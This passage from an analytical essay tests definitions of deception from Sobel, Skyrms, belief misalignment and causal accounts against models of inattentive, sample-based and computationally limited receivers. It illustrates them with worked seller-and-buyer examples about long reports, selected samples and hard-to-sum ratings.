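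Persson finds that when sellers are required to present information simply, they can complicate the product itself instead. A landlord can split one monthly rent into charges for maintenance, parking, laundry and moving in. Each charge may be clear, but a tenant who can examine only two learns little about the total. As splitting becomes cheaper, the landlord creates more charges, until nothing the tenant can learn about any two affects her decision.

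Definitions of deception handle this tactic less well. If the landlord could have stated the total on one line and did not, Sobel's definition applies as usual. If the rules allow only a list of charges, he has no clearer message to send about this lease, so under Sobel's definition he does not deceive the tenant. The choice of lease design kept her ignorant, but the definition compares only messages.

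### Rational inattention

When people choose their attention at a cost, economists usually turn to rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims founded. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, set it out in two steps. The receiver first chooses what kind of signal to get about the state, from a vague hint to a precise reading. She then takes the best action given that signal. She maximises

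average payoff − λ × I

Here λ is the cost of a unit of information and I is mutual information, the average amount by which the signal reduces her uncertainty:

I = H(prior) − average H(posterior), where H = −Σ P(state) × log P(state)

H is entropy, which is zero when the receiver is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. Her posteriors must average to the prior, so she uses Bayes' rule correctly and differs from the ideal receiver only in taking in less information. An early version by Sims capped I instead of penalizing it, which gives the receiver a fixed capacity in the same units.

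The best policy has a simple form. If U is the payoff from buying in a given state, and not buying gives 0, then

P(buy | state) = P(buy) × e^(U/λ) / (P(buy) × e^(U/λ) + 1 − P(buy))

P(buy) is her overall rate of buying, which the optimisation also determines. If the prior probability that the product is faulty is 0.2 and λ = 1, with natural logarithms, she buys 88% of sound products and 12% of faulty ones. If λ is above about 7.1, she gives quality no attention and buys every product.

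### Paying by the line

The natural cost for a written report is a price per line. Suppose the buyer commits to reading *k* of the 100 lines at a cost of *c* each. She finds an existing fault with probability *k*/100, which saves her 3, so reading saves 0.2 × 3 × *k*/100 = 0.006*k* on average. Her expected payoff is

0.2 + 0.006*k* − *ck*

Each line adds the same benefit and the same cost, so she reads everything if *c* is below 0.006 and nothing if it is above. At *c* = 0.003, reading everything leaves her with 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. At *c* = 0.01, it would leave her with −0.2, so she buys without reading and gets 0.2. If she could stop as soon as she found the fault, the threshold would rise only to about 0.0067. She would still either read nothing or keep reading until she found the fault or reached the end, because each line without the fault makes the next one slightly more likely to contain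 it.

If each line the buyer reads lowers her payoff by the same amount, she will never plan to read ten lines, whatever that amount is. She will plan to read ten only if the number of lines she can read is capped or each further line lowers her payoff by more than the last. For example, ten lines is her best choice if reading *k* lines lowers her payoff by a total of 0.0003*k*².

Filler also affects the two kinds of buyer differently. Suppose every report has *n* lines, whether the product is sound or faulty. Each extra line slightly lowers the ten-line buyer's chance of finding the fault. A buyer whose payoff falls by 0.003 for each line she reads will read every report of up to 200 lines and none that are longer.

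*Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) uses an entropy-based attention cost, based on the mutual information between the sender's message and the receiver's perception of it. This cost depends on how much she learns, not on how many lines she has to search. Learning whether the product is faulty takes 0.72 bits from a report of any length, so filler does not raise the cost. If she expects both long and short reports and λ is 1, she buys 12% of faulty products whichever report the seller sends. The long report then leaves her no worse informed than the short one, so it is no longer deceptive under Sobel's definition.

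This reflects the cost function more than it describes long reports, since a person looking for one line among a hundred has to search. Bloedel and Segal (2021) note in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* that the sender's "language" becomes important when the cost is not mutual information. Bloedel adds in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that a seller may then gain from simplifying or complicating the presentation, even by changing a colour or font. Judging whether filler is deceptive therefore requires a model in which presentation affects the cost.

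### What a sender gains by adjusting what he reveals

A sender facing an attentive receiver only has to consider how she will act on what he reveals. If the receiver is rationally inattentive, the sender must also give her a reason to listen. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor gives the judge no such reason, because she would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone. If listening took any effort, she would ignore him. Bloedel and Segal find that, with two states, a sender who always wants the same action reveals more to an inattentive receiver than he would if paying attention took no effort.

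Detailed messages can also benefit the sender. Bloedel and Segal find that when interests conflict and there are many possible states, the sender uses detailed messages to exploit inattention and induce mistakes. The formula for rational inattention shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all faults are mild and half are severe, and a product is worth −1 to the buyer with a mild fault and −5 with a severe one. If the sender reports only that a product is faulty, its average value is still −3 and she buys 12% of faulty products at λ = 1. If the sender also reports whether the fault is mild or severe, she buys 58% of mildly faulty products and 2% of severely faulty ones, or 30% of faulty products overall.

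With the detailed reports, the seller's sales rise from 73% to 79% of products. The buyer's average payoff, before any deduction for attention, also rises slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66, because she now makes most of her mistakes where they do her the least harm. The detail therefore helps her on average across all products, but it hurts her when a product has a mild fault, because her average loss is then 0.58 with the detailed reports and 0.12 with the plain ones.

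A sender who wants only to help may still do best to withhold information. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) consider a sender who cares about the quality of the receiver's decision but not about her effort. They show that full disclosure is always best only if there is a single issue to learn about. With several issues, the sender may withhold some information so that the receiver attends to the rest.

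*Optimal Attention Management* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, takes the example of a teacher and a student. The correct answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may give any number in between and loses the square of the error. His attention cost is κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after learning. He finds it worthwhile to tell two neighbouring messages apart if

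difference between the answers they call for ≥ √κ × distance between the beliefs they produce

Suppose the three answers are equally likely and κ is 0.6. With full disclosure, telling "true" from "uncertain" changes the student's answer by 1, but the right-hand side is √0.6 × √2 = 1.10, so the distinction isn't worthwhile for him. His best choice is to sort questions into two groups and answer 2/3 or −2/3, with an average squared error of 0.22. Suppose instead that the teacher labels a few true and false questions "uncertain", so that true and false questions each make up 6% of the questions with that label. The student's best answers to the three messages are still 1, 0 and −1, but the beliefs are closer together and the right-hand side falls just below 1. He now gives the messages his full attention, and his error falls to 0.05.

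By Sobel's definition, the teacher deceives the student about each true statement that she labels "uncertain". He gives the truth a probability of 0.06, which is below his prior of 1/3, when she could have made him certain of it. Yet her policy improves his answers overall, and without the few misleading labels he would not pay enough attention to benefit from the accurate ones. Regret averaged over all questions takes this into account, but a definition applied to one message in one state cannot.

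This result depends on the student choosing how much attention to give. Bloedel and Segal show that when the sender and receiver have the same interests and the receiver has a fixed capacity for mutual information, full disclosure is always best, because she can ignore whatever she does not need. The ten-line buyer also has a fixed capacity, but she cannot choose what she learns from her ten lines, so a helpful seller would send her the short report.

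Receivers can also have their own sources of information. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková and Montes (2021) let the receiver acquire further information, at a cost, after the sender's signal. In equilibrium she never does, because the sender provides everything she would have acquired, but the option still constrains him.

Suppose the prior probability of a fault is 0.3 and the seller can design an honest inspection, as the prosecutor designed his investigation. If the buyer has no other source of information, he designs it so that her belief in a fault is 0.25 whenever she buys. He sells 93% of all products, including 78% of the faulty ones, and her average payoff is 0. If she can acquire her own information at λ = 1, she does so whenever her belief is between about 0.03 and 0.64. To sell without triggering a check, he has to bring her belief down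 to about 0.03. He then sells 8% of faulty products, and her average payoff is 0.63, although she never acquires any information of her own.

Making information easier to get can hurt the receiver. Matysková and Montes describe a receiver who reacts more strongly to news than the sender would like. The sender withholds information to keep her from extreme actions, and the more easily she can learn for herself, the less he tells her, which leaves her worse off. They also cite a 2020 model by Wei in which a receiver who processes nearly everything with little effort gets very little useful information, because the sender does not have to make his message useful for her to attend to it.

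### Can a buyer who chose not to read be deceived?

If reading costs a buyer more than 0.006 per line, she buys without reading the 100-line report. This is her best choice given that cost and her knowledge that one product in five is faulty. If the product is faulty, whether the seller deceived her depends on the benchmark and on what she notices without reading.

Suppose she can see how long a report is. Only faulty products come with a short report, so a short one would have raised her belief in a fault to 1, while the long one leaves it at her prior of 0.2. Now suppose she throws reports away unopened, so neither report affects her belief. The receiver in Dall'Ara's *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) similarly gets no information unless she makes an effort that lowers her utility. The table gives the verdicts on the long report for a faulty product at this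 prior.

| Buyer | Belief in a fault after long report | Belief in a fault after short report | Sobel, deception | Regret in payoff, or belief misalignment | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 1 | 1 | No | No | No |
| Reads nothing, but sees the length | 0.2 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Throws reports away unopened | 0.2 | 0.2 | No | No | No |

The causal definition agrees with Sobel's for the buyer who sees the report's length, because the long report changes what she does. She would have refused the product after a short report, and the seller chose the long one to make the sale.

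The case against calling this deception is that the report did not change her belief, so it did not lead her to believe anything false. She accepted a known risk because it was worth taking, and on average she gets the payoff she expected. Maćkowiak (2025), in *Rational inattention and information provision experiments*, distinguishes available information from processed information, and only processed information affects beliefs. The seller made information about the fault available, and she decided not to process it. If that is deception, a firm with a long and accurate contract may deceive every customer who skips the terms. Fallis and Lewis would probably say that the seller kept her in the dark.

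However, she chose not to read because of a cost that sellers can influence. If every seller had to say on a single line whether the product was faulty, reading that line would cost her *c* and save her 0.6 on average, so she would read it whenever *c* was below 0.6. When *c* is between 0.006 and 0.6, she is uninformed because the report is long, not because she doesn't care about faults. Her choice was rational given the report's length, but that doesn't make her responsible for the length.

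The seller also does better on the prior-based tests by overwhelming the buyer completely. When she reads only ten lines of the long report and misses the fault, the report counts as slightly deceptive under belief misalignment. If the seller can discourage her from reading at all, her belief does not change and the report does not count as deceptive, even though she buys the faulty product in both cases.

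This makes the prior a poor benchmark when the seller controls how much effort reading takes. Sobel's definition, by contrast, can be too harsh on a seller whose other 99 lines are useful to somebody, because it depends only on whether a clearer message existed, not on what other readers would lose without those lines. Often they need not lose anything, because if sellers always put any fault on the first line, the buyer could read that line and stop.

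The defence that she chose not to read also holds only if she knows what she is skipping. Suppose she wrongly believes that sellers of faulty products always send the short report. When she sees 100 lines, she becomes certain that the product is sound and sees no reason to read them. Without a report, she would have put the probability of a fault at 0.3 and refused to buy, but now she buys and loses 3 if the product is faulty. Although she still chose not to read, the long report moved her belief in a fault from 0.3 to zero, so the prior-based tests count it as deceptive too.

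## Receivers who rely on samples

A buyer who has read ten of the hundred lines still has to decide what to infer about the other ninety. The ten-line receiver allows for what she skipped, but many people treat the part they saw as if it were the whole. A buyer who does this is an extrapolator, and she concludes from ten clean lines that all hundred are clean.

Economists have modelled people who extrapolate from samples and senders who choose what goes into those samples. That work covers games, markets and experiments but doesn't address definitions of deception, so the verdicts below are new. The numerical examples are also new unless credited to a paper.

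### Two readings of ten clean lines

Suppose the prior probability of a fault is 0.3 and every seller of a faulty product sends the long report. After reading ten clean lines, the correct updater puts the probability of a fault at 0.278, as before, and does not buy. The extrapolator puts it at 0 and buys. When the product is faulty, the extrapolator misses the fault nine times in ten, and her average payoff is −2.7.

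Either buyer would have got 0 by acting on the prior. The prior-based regret is therefore 2.7 for the extrapolator and 0 for the correct updater, so only the extrapolator's case counts as deception under that test. Under Sobel's test, both cases count as deception when the buyer misses the fault, because the short report would have raised either buyer's belief in a fault to 1. The extrapolator's belief is also what Sobel calls completely inaccurate, since it puts zero probability on the true state.

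The extrapolator ends up with the same beliefs as the buyer who wrongly expected sellers of faulty products to send short reports, but she needs a different remedy. If someone tells that buyer what sellers really do, she revises her belief to 0.278 and stops buying. The extrapolator may already know what sellers do, and telling her doesn't help because her mistake is about what ten lines can prove. This matters for Lang and colleagues' definition, where the verdict depended on whether the receiver's beliefs follow the sender's policy, because the extrapolator's beliefs never do. She values the average product at 0.88 under the long-report policy and at −0.2, the true figure, under the short-report policy, so the long report is deceptive inflation even if she knows which policy is in force.

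### Why extrapolated beliefs do not average to the prior

Ten lines come up clean for 97% of products and reveal a fault for the other 3%. The two buyers' average beliefs in a fault are

correct updater: 0.97 × 0.278 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.30

extrapolator: 0.97 × 0 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.03

Multiplying a correct belief by the frequency of the sample it is based on gives the share of all products that are faulty and produce that sample. Here the shares are 0.27 and 0.03, which add up to the 0.30 of products that are faulty. The extrapolator's belief of zero leaves out the 0.27 whose fault lies outside the ten lines.

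Extrapolating from a sample is less harmful when the buyer wants to know a proportion. If she reads ten of a hundred customer reviews at random and assumes the overall share of complaints is the same as in her sample, her estimate is right on average, whatever the true share. She goes wrong when her decision depends on a single line, because most samples omit that line and she takes its absence from the sample as proof that it doesn't exist.

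Sample size affects the two buyers differently. The table assumes a prior of 0.3 and a faulty product with a long report. It averages beliefs over all the lines that the buyer might have read.

| Lines read | Correct updater: belief after clean lines | Correct updater: average belief | Correct updater: regret | Extrapolator: average belief | Extrapolator: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.298 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 | 2.97 |
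| 10 | 0.278 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.70 |
| 23 | 0.248 | 0.42 | 2.31 | 0.23 | 2.31 |
| 50 | 0.176 | 0.59 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 99 | 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The extrapolator buys after a single clean line, so her regret is highest when she has read almost nothing. After 23 or more clean lines, the correct updater buys too. The two then behave identically, so a test based on payoffs can't distinguish a buyer who knows the risk from one who thinks there is none.

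A test based on average beliefs does distinguish them, but only if the extrapolator reads fewer than 30 lines. Her average belief in a fault equals the fraction of the report that she reads, so above 30 lines it exceeds the prior. The long report is then no longer deceptive on average under belief misalignment, although she is still certain of a falsehood whenever she misses the fault. Under Sobel's definition, the report is deceptive towards both buyers at every sample size below 100.

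### Trying each option once

Some receivers rely on samples instead of starting from a prior. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, describe a newcomer to a town who has to choose a route to work. She doesn't know how congested the roads are, so she drives each route once and then always takes the one that was quickest. If a baseball game blocks the best road on the day she tries it, she rejects that road for good.

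In their model, every player chooses this way, so each one's choice becomes part of what the next one samples. Let α(a) be the probability that a player chooses action a. The players are in equilibrium, which Osborne and Rubinstein call an S(1)-equilibrium, if for every action

α(a) = probability that a gives the best result when a player tries each action once against opponents who follow α

In one of their games, action a yields 2 against an opponent who plays a and 4 against one who plays b, while action b yields 3 against a and 1 against b. A player's trial of a beats her trial of b if her opponent plays b when she tries a, or if her opponent plays a when she tries a and b when she tries b. In equilibrium, the probability of playing a, α(a), equals the probability that a wins this comparison, so α(a) = α(b) + α(a)α(b), which gives α(a) = 0.62. In the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, where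 players know the odds they face, α(a) is 0.75.

If players instead try each action *K* times and compare the averages, then as *K* grows, any limit of the equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. More sampling need not make players better off. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, players earn about 0.66 on average when each samples once, but close to zero when each samples many times, because better-informed players settle on an action that is individually best but leaves them all worse off.

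Samplers also credit an action with results that it did not cause. Suppose two people each own two books and value each of the other's books three times as much as one of their own. Either may give books away, but a gift never obliges the other to give anything back, so a player who understood the game would give nothing. Yet there is an S(1)-equilibrium in which players give away at least one book 48% of the time. A player who happened to receive two books when she gave one away remembers giving as the better choice.

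In the product example, a buyer who knows nothing about the product asks one earlier customer how the purchase turned out, and buys if that customer was satisfied. When 30% of products are faulty, she buys 70% of the time, although the average product is worth −0.2 to her. If she asks ten customers and compares their average result with 0, she buys 38% of the time, and with a hundred customers 14%. The seller has sent no message in these cases, so Sobel's definition does not apply. If the seller chooses which customer she asks, he will choose a satisfied one. That choice is deceptive under Sobel's definition when her own product is faulty, because a dissatisfied customer would have led her not to buy.

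Definitions that compare the receiver's belief with her prior have a different problem, because she has no prior. An analyst could use the true fault rate of 0.3 as the benchmark instead, but then the test would no longer measure how much the sender changed her belief.

### Markets where buyers rely on anecdotes

Sellers can profit from samplers without saying anything false. *The market for quacks* (Spiegler, 2006) models patients who recover with the same probability whether or not they buy treatment. Rational patients would buy nothing, but patients who reason from anecdotes buy treatment and end up worse off, which sustains the market.

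Suppose half of all patients recover whether or not they are treated, and each patient hears one story about a treated person and one about an untreated person. A quarter of patients hear that the treated person recovered and the untreated one did not, and they pay for treatment if it costs less than recovery is worth. If there are ten healers and a patient hears a story about each, at least one story almost always ends in recovery. She then buys whenever the untreated person stayed ill, which is half the time. When the recovery rate is near 0 or 1, the treated and untreated stories seldom differ and few patients buy, which fits Spiegler's finding that the loss does not rise steadily with the recovery rate. Szech extends the analysis to specialists of differing quality and finds an equilibrium in which welfare converges to zero as the number of firms grows.

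It is hard to say who deceives these patients. If the stories come from random acquaintances, no healer chose them. A healer could send a clearer message by admitting that his treatment does nothing, but a patient who listens only to anecdotes would ignore it. In that case, Sobel's definition does not count the healer's silence as deceptive.

The sender has a larger role when the receiver samples from a price list. *Competition over agents with boundedly rational expectations* (Spiegler 2006) studies firms that set many prices at once for a consumer who can't take them all in and evaluates them by sampling. More competition leads the firms to obfuscate more instead of pricing more competitively, and consumers may end up worse off.

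Suppose one bank charges 5 for each of ten services, and another charges 4 for nine of them and 24 for the tenth. A customer who needs all ten would pay 50 at the first bank and 60 at the second. If she looks up one random service at each, the second bank seems cheaper nine times in ten. Every price on its list is true, but the bank deceives her by Sobel's standard if it could have printed the total. The more banks she compares, the lower the price she sees must be to attract her, which may be one reason competition encourages this kind of pricing.

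### When the sender picks the sample

The ten lines in the product example were random. If the seller instead picks which lines the buyer reads, he can always leave out the fault, so she learns nothing from a clean selection. If she knows that he picked the lines, her belief that the product is faulty stays at the prior of 0.3 and she refuses to buy, however many lines he shows her. If he shows her fifty and she thinks they are random, she calculates a belief of 0.176 and buys every faulty product, for a regret of 3. She does not extrapolate, and her arithmetic would be correct for a random sample, so her only mistake is about how the lines were chosen.

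The product's fault is easy to hide because it is the only one. Noisy data are harder to manipulate, because even the best result depends partly on the truth. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees *n* random observations with one who sees the best *n* out of a larger number, *k*, and knows they were selected. One of its examples is the French *agrégation*, an examination for teachers in which candidates draw two subjects and choose one.

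Selection can make the evaluator better informed. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and each trial measures it with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A researcher who always wants approval runs *k* trials and reports the highest result. The evaluator loses equally from accepting a useless treatment and rejecting a useful one. An evaluator who knows *k* demands a higher result as *k* grows. An unwary evaluator assumes the researcher ran one trial and accepts any result above 0.5, whatever *k* is.

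| Trials run | Evaluator who knows: wrong decisions | Unwary evaluator: wrong decisions | Unwary evaluator: accepts a useless treatment | Unwary evaluator: average belief that a useless treatment is useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 27% | 31% | 52% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 19% | 49% | 98% | 0.28 |

The evaluator who knows *k* gains because the highest of several normal draws varies less than a single draw, so the reported result tracks the true effect more closely. This gain depends on the distribution of the noise. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that for a single reported observation, selection always helps the evaluator if −log *F* is logconcave, where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the noise, and always harms the evaluator if it is logconvex. Normal noise meets the first condition and exponential noise the second. If the noise in the treatment example were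 exponential with mean 1, choosing the better of two trials would raise the share of wrong decisions from 18% to 27%. This is because, with exponential noise, a result below 1 proves that the treatment is useless, and a researcher who can choose between two results is less likely to have to report such a result.

The unwary evaluator does no worse with two trials than with one. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) show in an earlier draft of *Strategic Sample Selection* that this holds whenever the noise is symmetric and the evaluator is initially indifferent. Selection makes her accept more useless treatments and reject fewer useful ones, and these effects cancel out, so a test of average harm would detect no problem. A test of beliefs would detect one, because when the treatment is useless, the average probability she assigns to the truth falls from the prior of 0.5 to 0.49. This can't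 happen to an evaluator who knows *k*, since correct updating never lowers the average probability assigned to the truth.

Under Sobel's definition, the researcher who reports the better of two results on a useless treatment deceives both evaluators, because the worse result would have brought either of them closer to the truth. But if the noise is normally distributed, the evaluator who knows about the selection makes fewer mistakes than if the researcher had picked a result at random. As in the example of the teacher who mislabels a few questions, judging each message separately classifies a message as deceptive even though the practice behind it helps the receiver overall.

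An evaluator may even want to limit how many results she sees. If a researcher can report as many as he likes, the same reasoning that forces Grossman's seller to disclose implies that she in effect learns them all, and she has to read them all. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if trials are cheap enough and the noise follows a suitable distribution, such as the normal, she does better by agreeing to look at only one result, because the researcher then runs many more trials and the best of them is very informative.

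Other ways of manipulating a trial can harm the evaluator. *Persuasion bias in science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) compares three in a model with binary outcomes. When accepting a treatment is costly enough, the evaluator gains if the researcher uses subjects' baseline health to decide who gets the treatment. The evaluator loses if the researcher recruits the subjects who will respond best or reports outcomes selectively.

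These benefits depend on evaluators correctly accounting for selection, and laboratory evidence suggests that they often do not. In *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection*, subjects playing researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but those playing evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

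### Checking a single fact

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can check only one of two facts before accepting or refusing a request. They look for the rule that leads to the fewest mistakes when the speaker says whatever makes acceptance most likely.

Suppose a product has two qualities, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and is worth buying if they add up to at least 1. A buyer who always checks the same quality does best to buy when it is at least 1/2, and she is wrong a quarter of the time. If she lets the seller choose, he shows her the better one. She then knows that the other quality is lower, so if the shown value is *t*, the product is worth buying with probability (2*t* − 1)/*t*. This probability reaches one half at *t* = 2/3, so she does best to buy when the shown value is at least 2/3, and she is wrong a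 sixth of the time.

An extrapolator assumes that the hidden quality matches the visible one, so she buys whenever the one she sees is at least 1/2. She is wrong a quarter of the time, no more often than if she had picked which quality to see, but here every mistake is a purchase she should have refused.

A buyer who uses the better rule can still be deceived in particular cases. Suppose a seller's product scores 0.8 and 0.1, and he makes the sale by showing the 0.8. The careful buyer's belief that the product is not worth buying falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the extrapolator's falls to 0. If he had shown the 0.1, both would have been certain that it was not worth buying. Sobel's test and belief misalignment both count this as deception of either buyer, even though the careful buyer expected him to show the higher score and set her threshold accordingly.

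## Receivers with limited computation

A buyer can have all the relevant facts and still fail to work out what follows from them. Suppose a product's rating is 10 if it is sound and 1 if it is faulty. The seller can send a plain report, which gives the rating as one number, or a complex report, which gives twenty whole numbers that add up to the rating. A program draws the first nineteen numbers at random between −10 and 10 and chooses the twentieth to make the total right. Assume for now that sellers of sound products always send complex reports.

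The buyer sees all twenty numbers but adds only the first ten. The total of those ten is just as likely for a faulty product as for a sound one, so her belief in a fault stays at the prior. Adding nineteen numbers wouldn't change her belief either, whereas a buyer who read 99 lines of the long report was almost certain to find the fault.

The two formal models below come from logic and game theory, and neither defines deception. The verdicts and the calculations for the rated product are new.

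### What Bayes' rule takes for granted

Applying Bayes' rule requires the probability of the message in each state. A sound product never comes with twenty numbers that add up to 1, so P(message | sound) is zero and the rule assigns probability 1 to a fault, even if the buyer hasn't added the numbers. The same holds for any probabilities that obey the usual axioms. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, so a buyer who is certain of the twenty numbers must also be certain of their total.

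Logicians usually model what a person knows by the set of possible worlds that her information leaves open. She knows whatever is true in all of them. These twenty numbers add up to 1 in every possible world, so in this model she knows that they do. As *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* explains, agents in such a model know all the logical consequences of what they know, a property logicians call logical omniscience.

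Treating the answer as a matter of chance is one way to give the buyer a belief before she finishes the sum. Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) begins with a game in which a player is asked whether a long odd number is prime. She gets $2 if she is right, loses $1,000 if she is wrong and gets $1 if she declines to answer. If computation took no time or effort, she should work out the answer however long the number was, but most people would decline once it got long enough. About 3% of odd numbers near 2¹⁰⁰ are prime, so a player who knew only that would lose about $27 on average by guessing "composite".

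Halpern and Pass suggest representing her uncertainty with two states of nature, one in which the number is prime and one in which it is composite, with probabilities that reflect her prior beliefs. One of these states is mathematically impossible, but she doesn't know which. The ten-number buyer's belief of 0.2 is of this kind. It is a sensible guide to action, but it breaks the axioms because she is certain of the twenty numbers and still gives a probability of 0.8 to a total that isn't their sum.

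Pretending that she saw only the first ten numbers would restore the axioms, but it would ignore the twentieth, which she also saw. The twentieth number is a weak clue to the rating because it has to offset the others. To use it correctly, she would need the probability of every total that nineteen random numbers can produce. Calculating these probabilities takes far more arithmetic than finishing the sum.

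### Knowing what a procedure can derive

Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced a different approach in 1994, called algorithmic knowledge, in which people know only what they can compute. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* gives a formal version. It has a set of worlds, a subset that the agent considers possible, a list of the basic facts that hold in each world, and an algorithm A. Given a statement φ, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and

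the agent knows φ if and only if A(φ) = "Yes"

The answer "?" means that the agent can't compute whether φ is true. An algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only for statements that are true in every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only for statements that are false in at least one of them. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* uses "implicit knowledge" for what follows from the agent's information and "explicit knowledge" for what she can compute.

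After a complex report on a faulty product, every buyer implicitly knows that the rating is 1. The ideal receiver also knows it explicitly, because her algorithm adds the numbers and returns "Yes". The ten-number buyer's algorithm returns "?". If a careless buyer adds all the numbers but makes a slip, her algorithm may return "Yes" for "the rating is 10", which would make it unsound.

A true report, however complex, can leave a buyer with a sound algorithm uninformed, but it can't give her false knowledge. The same report can give the careless buyer false knowledge, which is closer to what most people mean by deception. The logic in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* treats "No" and "?" alike, since the agent lacks explicit knowledge in both cases. To distinguish the two buyers, we also have to ask about the opposite statement. For "the product is sound", the careless buyer's algorithm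 returns "Yes", while the ten-number buyer's again returns "?".

The model doesn't specify what a buyer does after a "?". She might fall back on her prior, as the ten-number buyer does, or refuse to buy anything she can't check. The seller's complex report works only if she falls back on her prior.

It is also hard to say which algorithms a person can run. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* suggests modelling feasible knowledge with efficient algorithms, such as those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Addition passes that test, so the test doesn't separate people who will add twenty numbers from people who won't. To separate them, a model needs a limit on the number of steps or a penalty for each step.

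### Strategies as machines

Halpern and Pass model games in which computation affects the players' payoffs. In a standard game with private information, a strategy gives an action for each thing the player might know, and the computation needed to work out that action doesn't affect the payoff. In their machine games, each player instead chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. A complexity function assigns a number, such as the running time, to each machine on each input. A player's payoff depends on the facts, the actions that the machines output and the machines' complexity. The machines are in Nash equilibrium if no player could raise their average payoff by choosing a different machine.

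Suppose each addition reduces the buyer's payoff by 0.04 and the prior probability of a fault is 0.2. A machine that buys everything gives her a payoff of 0.2. A machine that adds all twenty numbers and buys only if the total is 10 gives her 0.8 − 19 × 0.04 = 0.04. There is therefore an equilibrium in which she buys without adding, and sellers of faulty products send complex reports because a plain one would lose them the sale. If complex reports had only fifteen numbers, adding them would give her 0.8 − 14 × 0.04 = 0.24, so she would add them and catch every fault.

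The buyer's choice of machine is best on average but not for every report. If a particular list adds up to 1, the best machine refuses without computing anything, but she can't know that without adding the numbers. Halpern and Pass make the same point about primes. In an ordinary game, a strategy that is best on average is also best given anything the player might learn, and perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires the receiver to respond well to every message. That requirement makes little sense for a receiver whose utility falls as she computes more, so the equilibrium condition in machine games applies only to the machine she chose in advance.

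Other standard results fail too. A Nash equilibrium may not exist, even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player loses 2 points for using a machine that plays at random and 1 point for using one that always plays the same move. Each player then does better by always playing the move that beats the opponent's most likely one than by playing at random, so neither randomises. But if both use fixed moves, at least one of them wants to switch. The revelation principle, which lets economists replace any equilibrium with one in which players truthfully report everything they know to a mediator, also fails when full reports are too burdensome to send.

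Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium does exist under either of two sets of conditions, both of which require that players have only finitely many possible pieces of private information:

- Computation is free, the machines' outputs have limited length, and a program can calculate the game's probabilities and payoffs to any precision.
- Computation may be costly, but players can randomise for free among finitely many machines that don't themselves randomise. The proof again assumes that a program can calculate the probabilities and payoffs.

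Without these conditions, an approximate equilibrium still exists, in which no player can gain more than some amount ε by switching, though ε may be large. The equilibrium in the product example doesn't depend on the theorems, because nobody in it randomises.

Players in machine games are still logically omniscient when they choose a machine. The buyer loses utility by adding numbers but not by working out which machine is best or how likely each outcome is. Halpern and Pass think this suits players with enough experience to know how each machine performs, and they leave modeling the effort of these calculations to later work. A first-time buyer doesn't know how often adding the numbers would keep her from buying a faulty product, so the model overstates what she knows.

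In this framework, a sender can also use a pattern that the receiver observes but can't detect. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long sequence of zeros and ones. No program within a given limit on size and running time can correctly guess the next digit much more than half the time. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, a tennis player uses such a sequence to decide where to serve. If predicting takes any effort, the opponent does best not to try, although an opponent with unlimited computing power could work out the seed from the early serves and predict the rest. The example relies on unproven conjectures in number theory, such as the conjecture that products of large primes are hard to factor.

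### Verdicts on the twenty numbers

The table applies the definitions to a complex report on a faulty product when all sellers send complex reports. The prior probability of a fault is 0.2. The last column is for a careless buyer who adds all twenty numbers but mistakes one rating for the other a quarter of the time, and who knows her error rate. If she gets a total of 10, she puts the probability of a fault at 0.05/0.65 = 0.08 and buys.

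| Definition | Ideal receiver | Adds ten numbers | Adds twenty and wrongly gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel, deception | No | Yes | Yes |
| Skyrms, with the report as the signal | No | No | No |
| Skyrms, with her total as the signal | No | No | Yes |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, regret in payoff | No | No | No |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, belief misalignment | No | No | Yes |
| Causal definition | No | Yes | Yes |

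The ten-number buyer's belief in a fault is 0.2 after the complex report and would have been 1 after the plain one, so the complex report deceives her under Sobel's definition. Sobel calls a belief rational if it follows from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, and hers doesn't, since the rule gives 1. The definition considers only her beliefs about the product, 0.2 and 0.8, which look like ordinary probabilities. The breach of logic is visible only when we also consider her beliefs about the numbers.

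Skyrms's definition can't give the same result without a new notion of information. The complex report raises the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 1, however bad the buyer is at arithmetic. If we count the total of her first ten numbers as the signal, the probability stays at 0.2, so the signal isn't misleading either. By this measure, the ten-line buyer who missed the fault was at least slightly misled.

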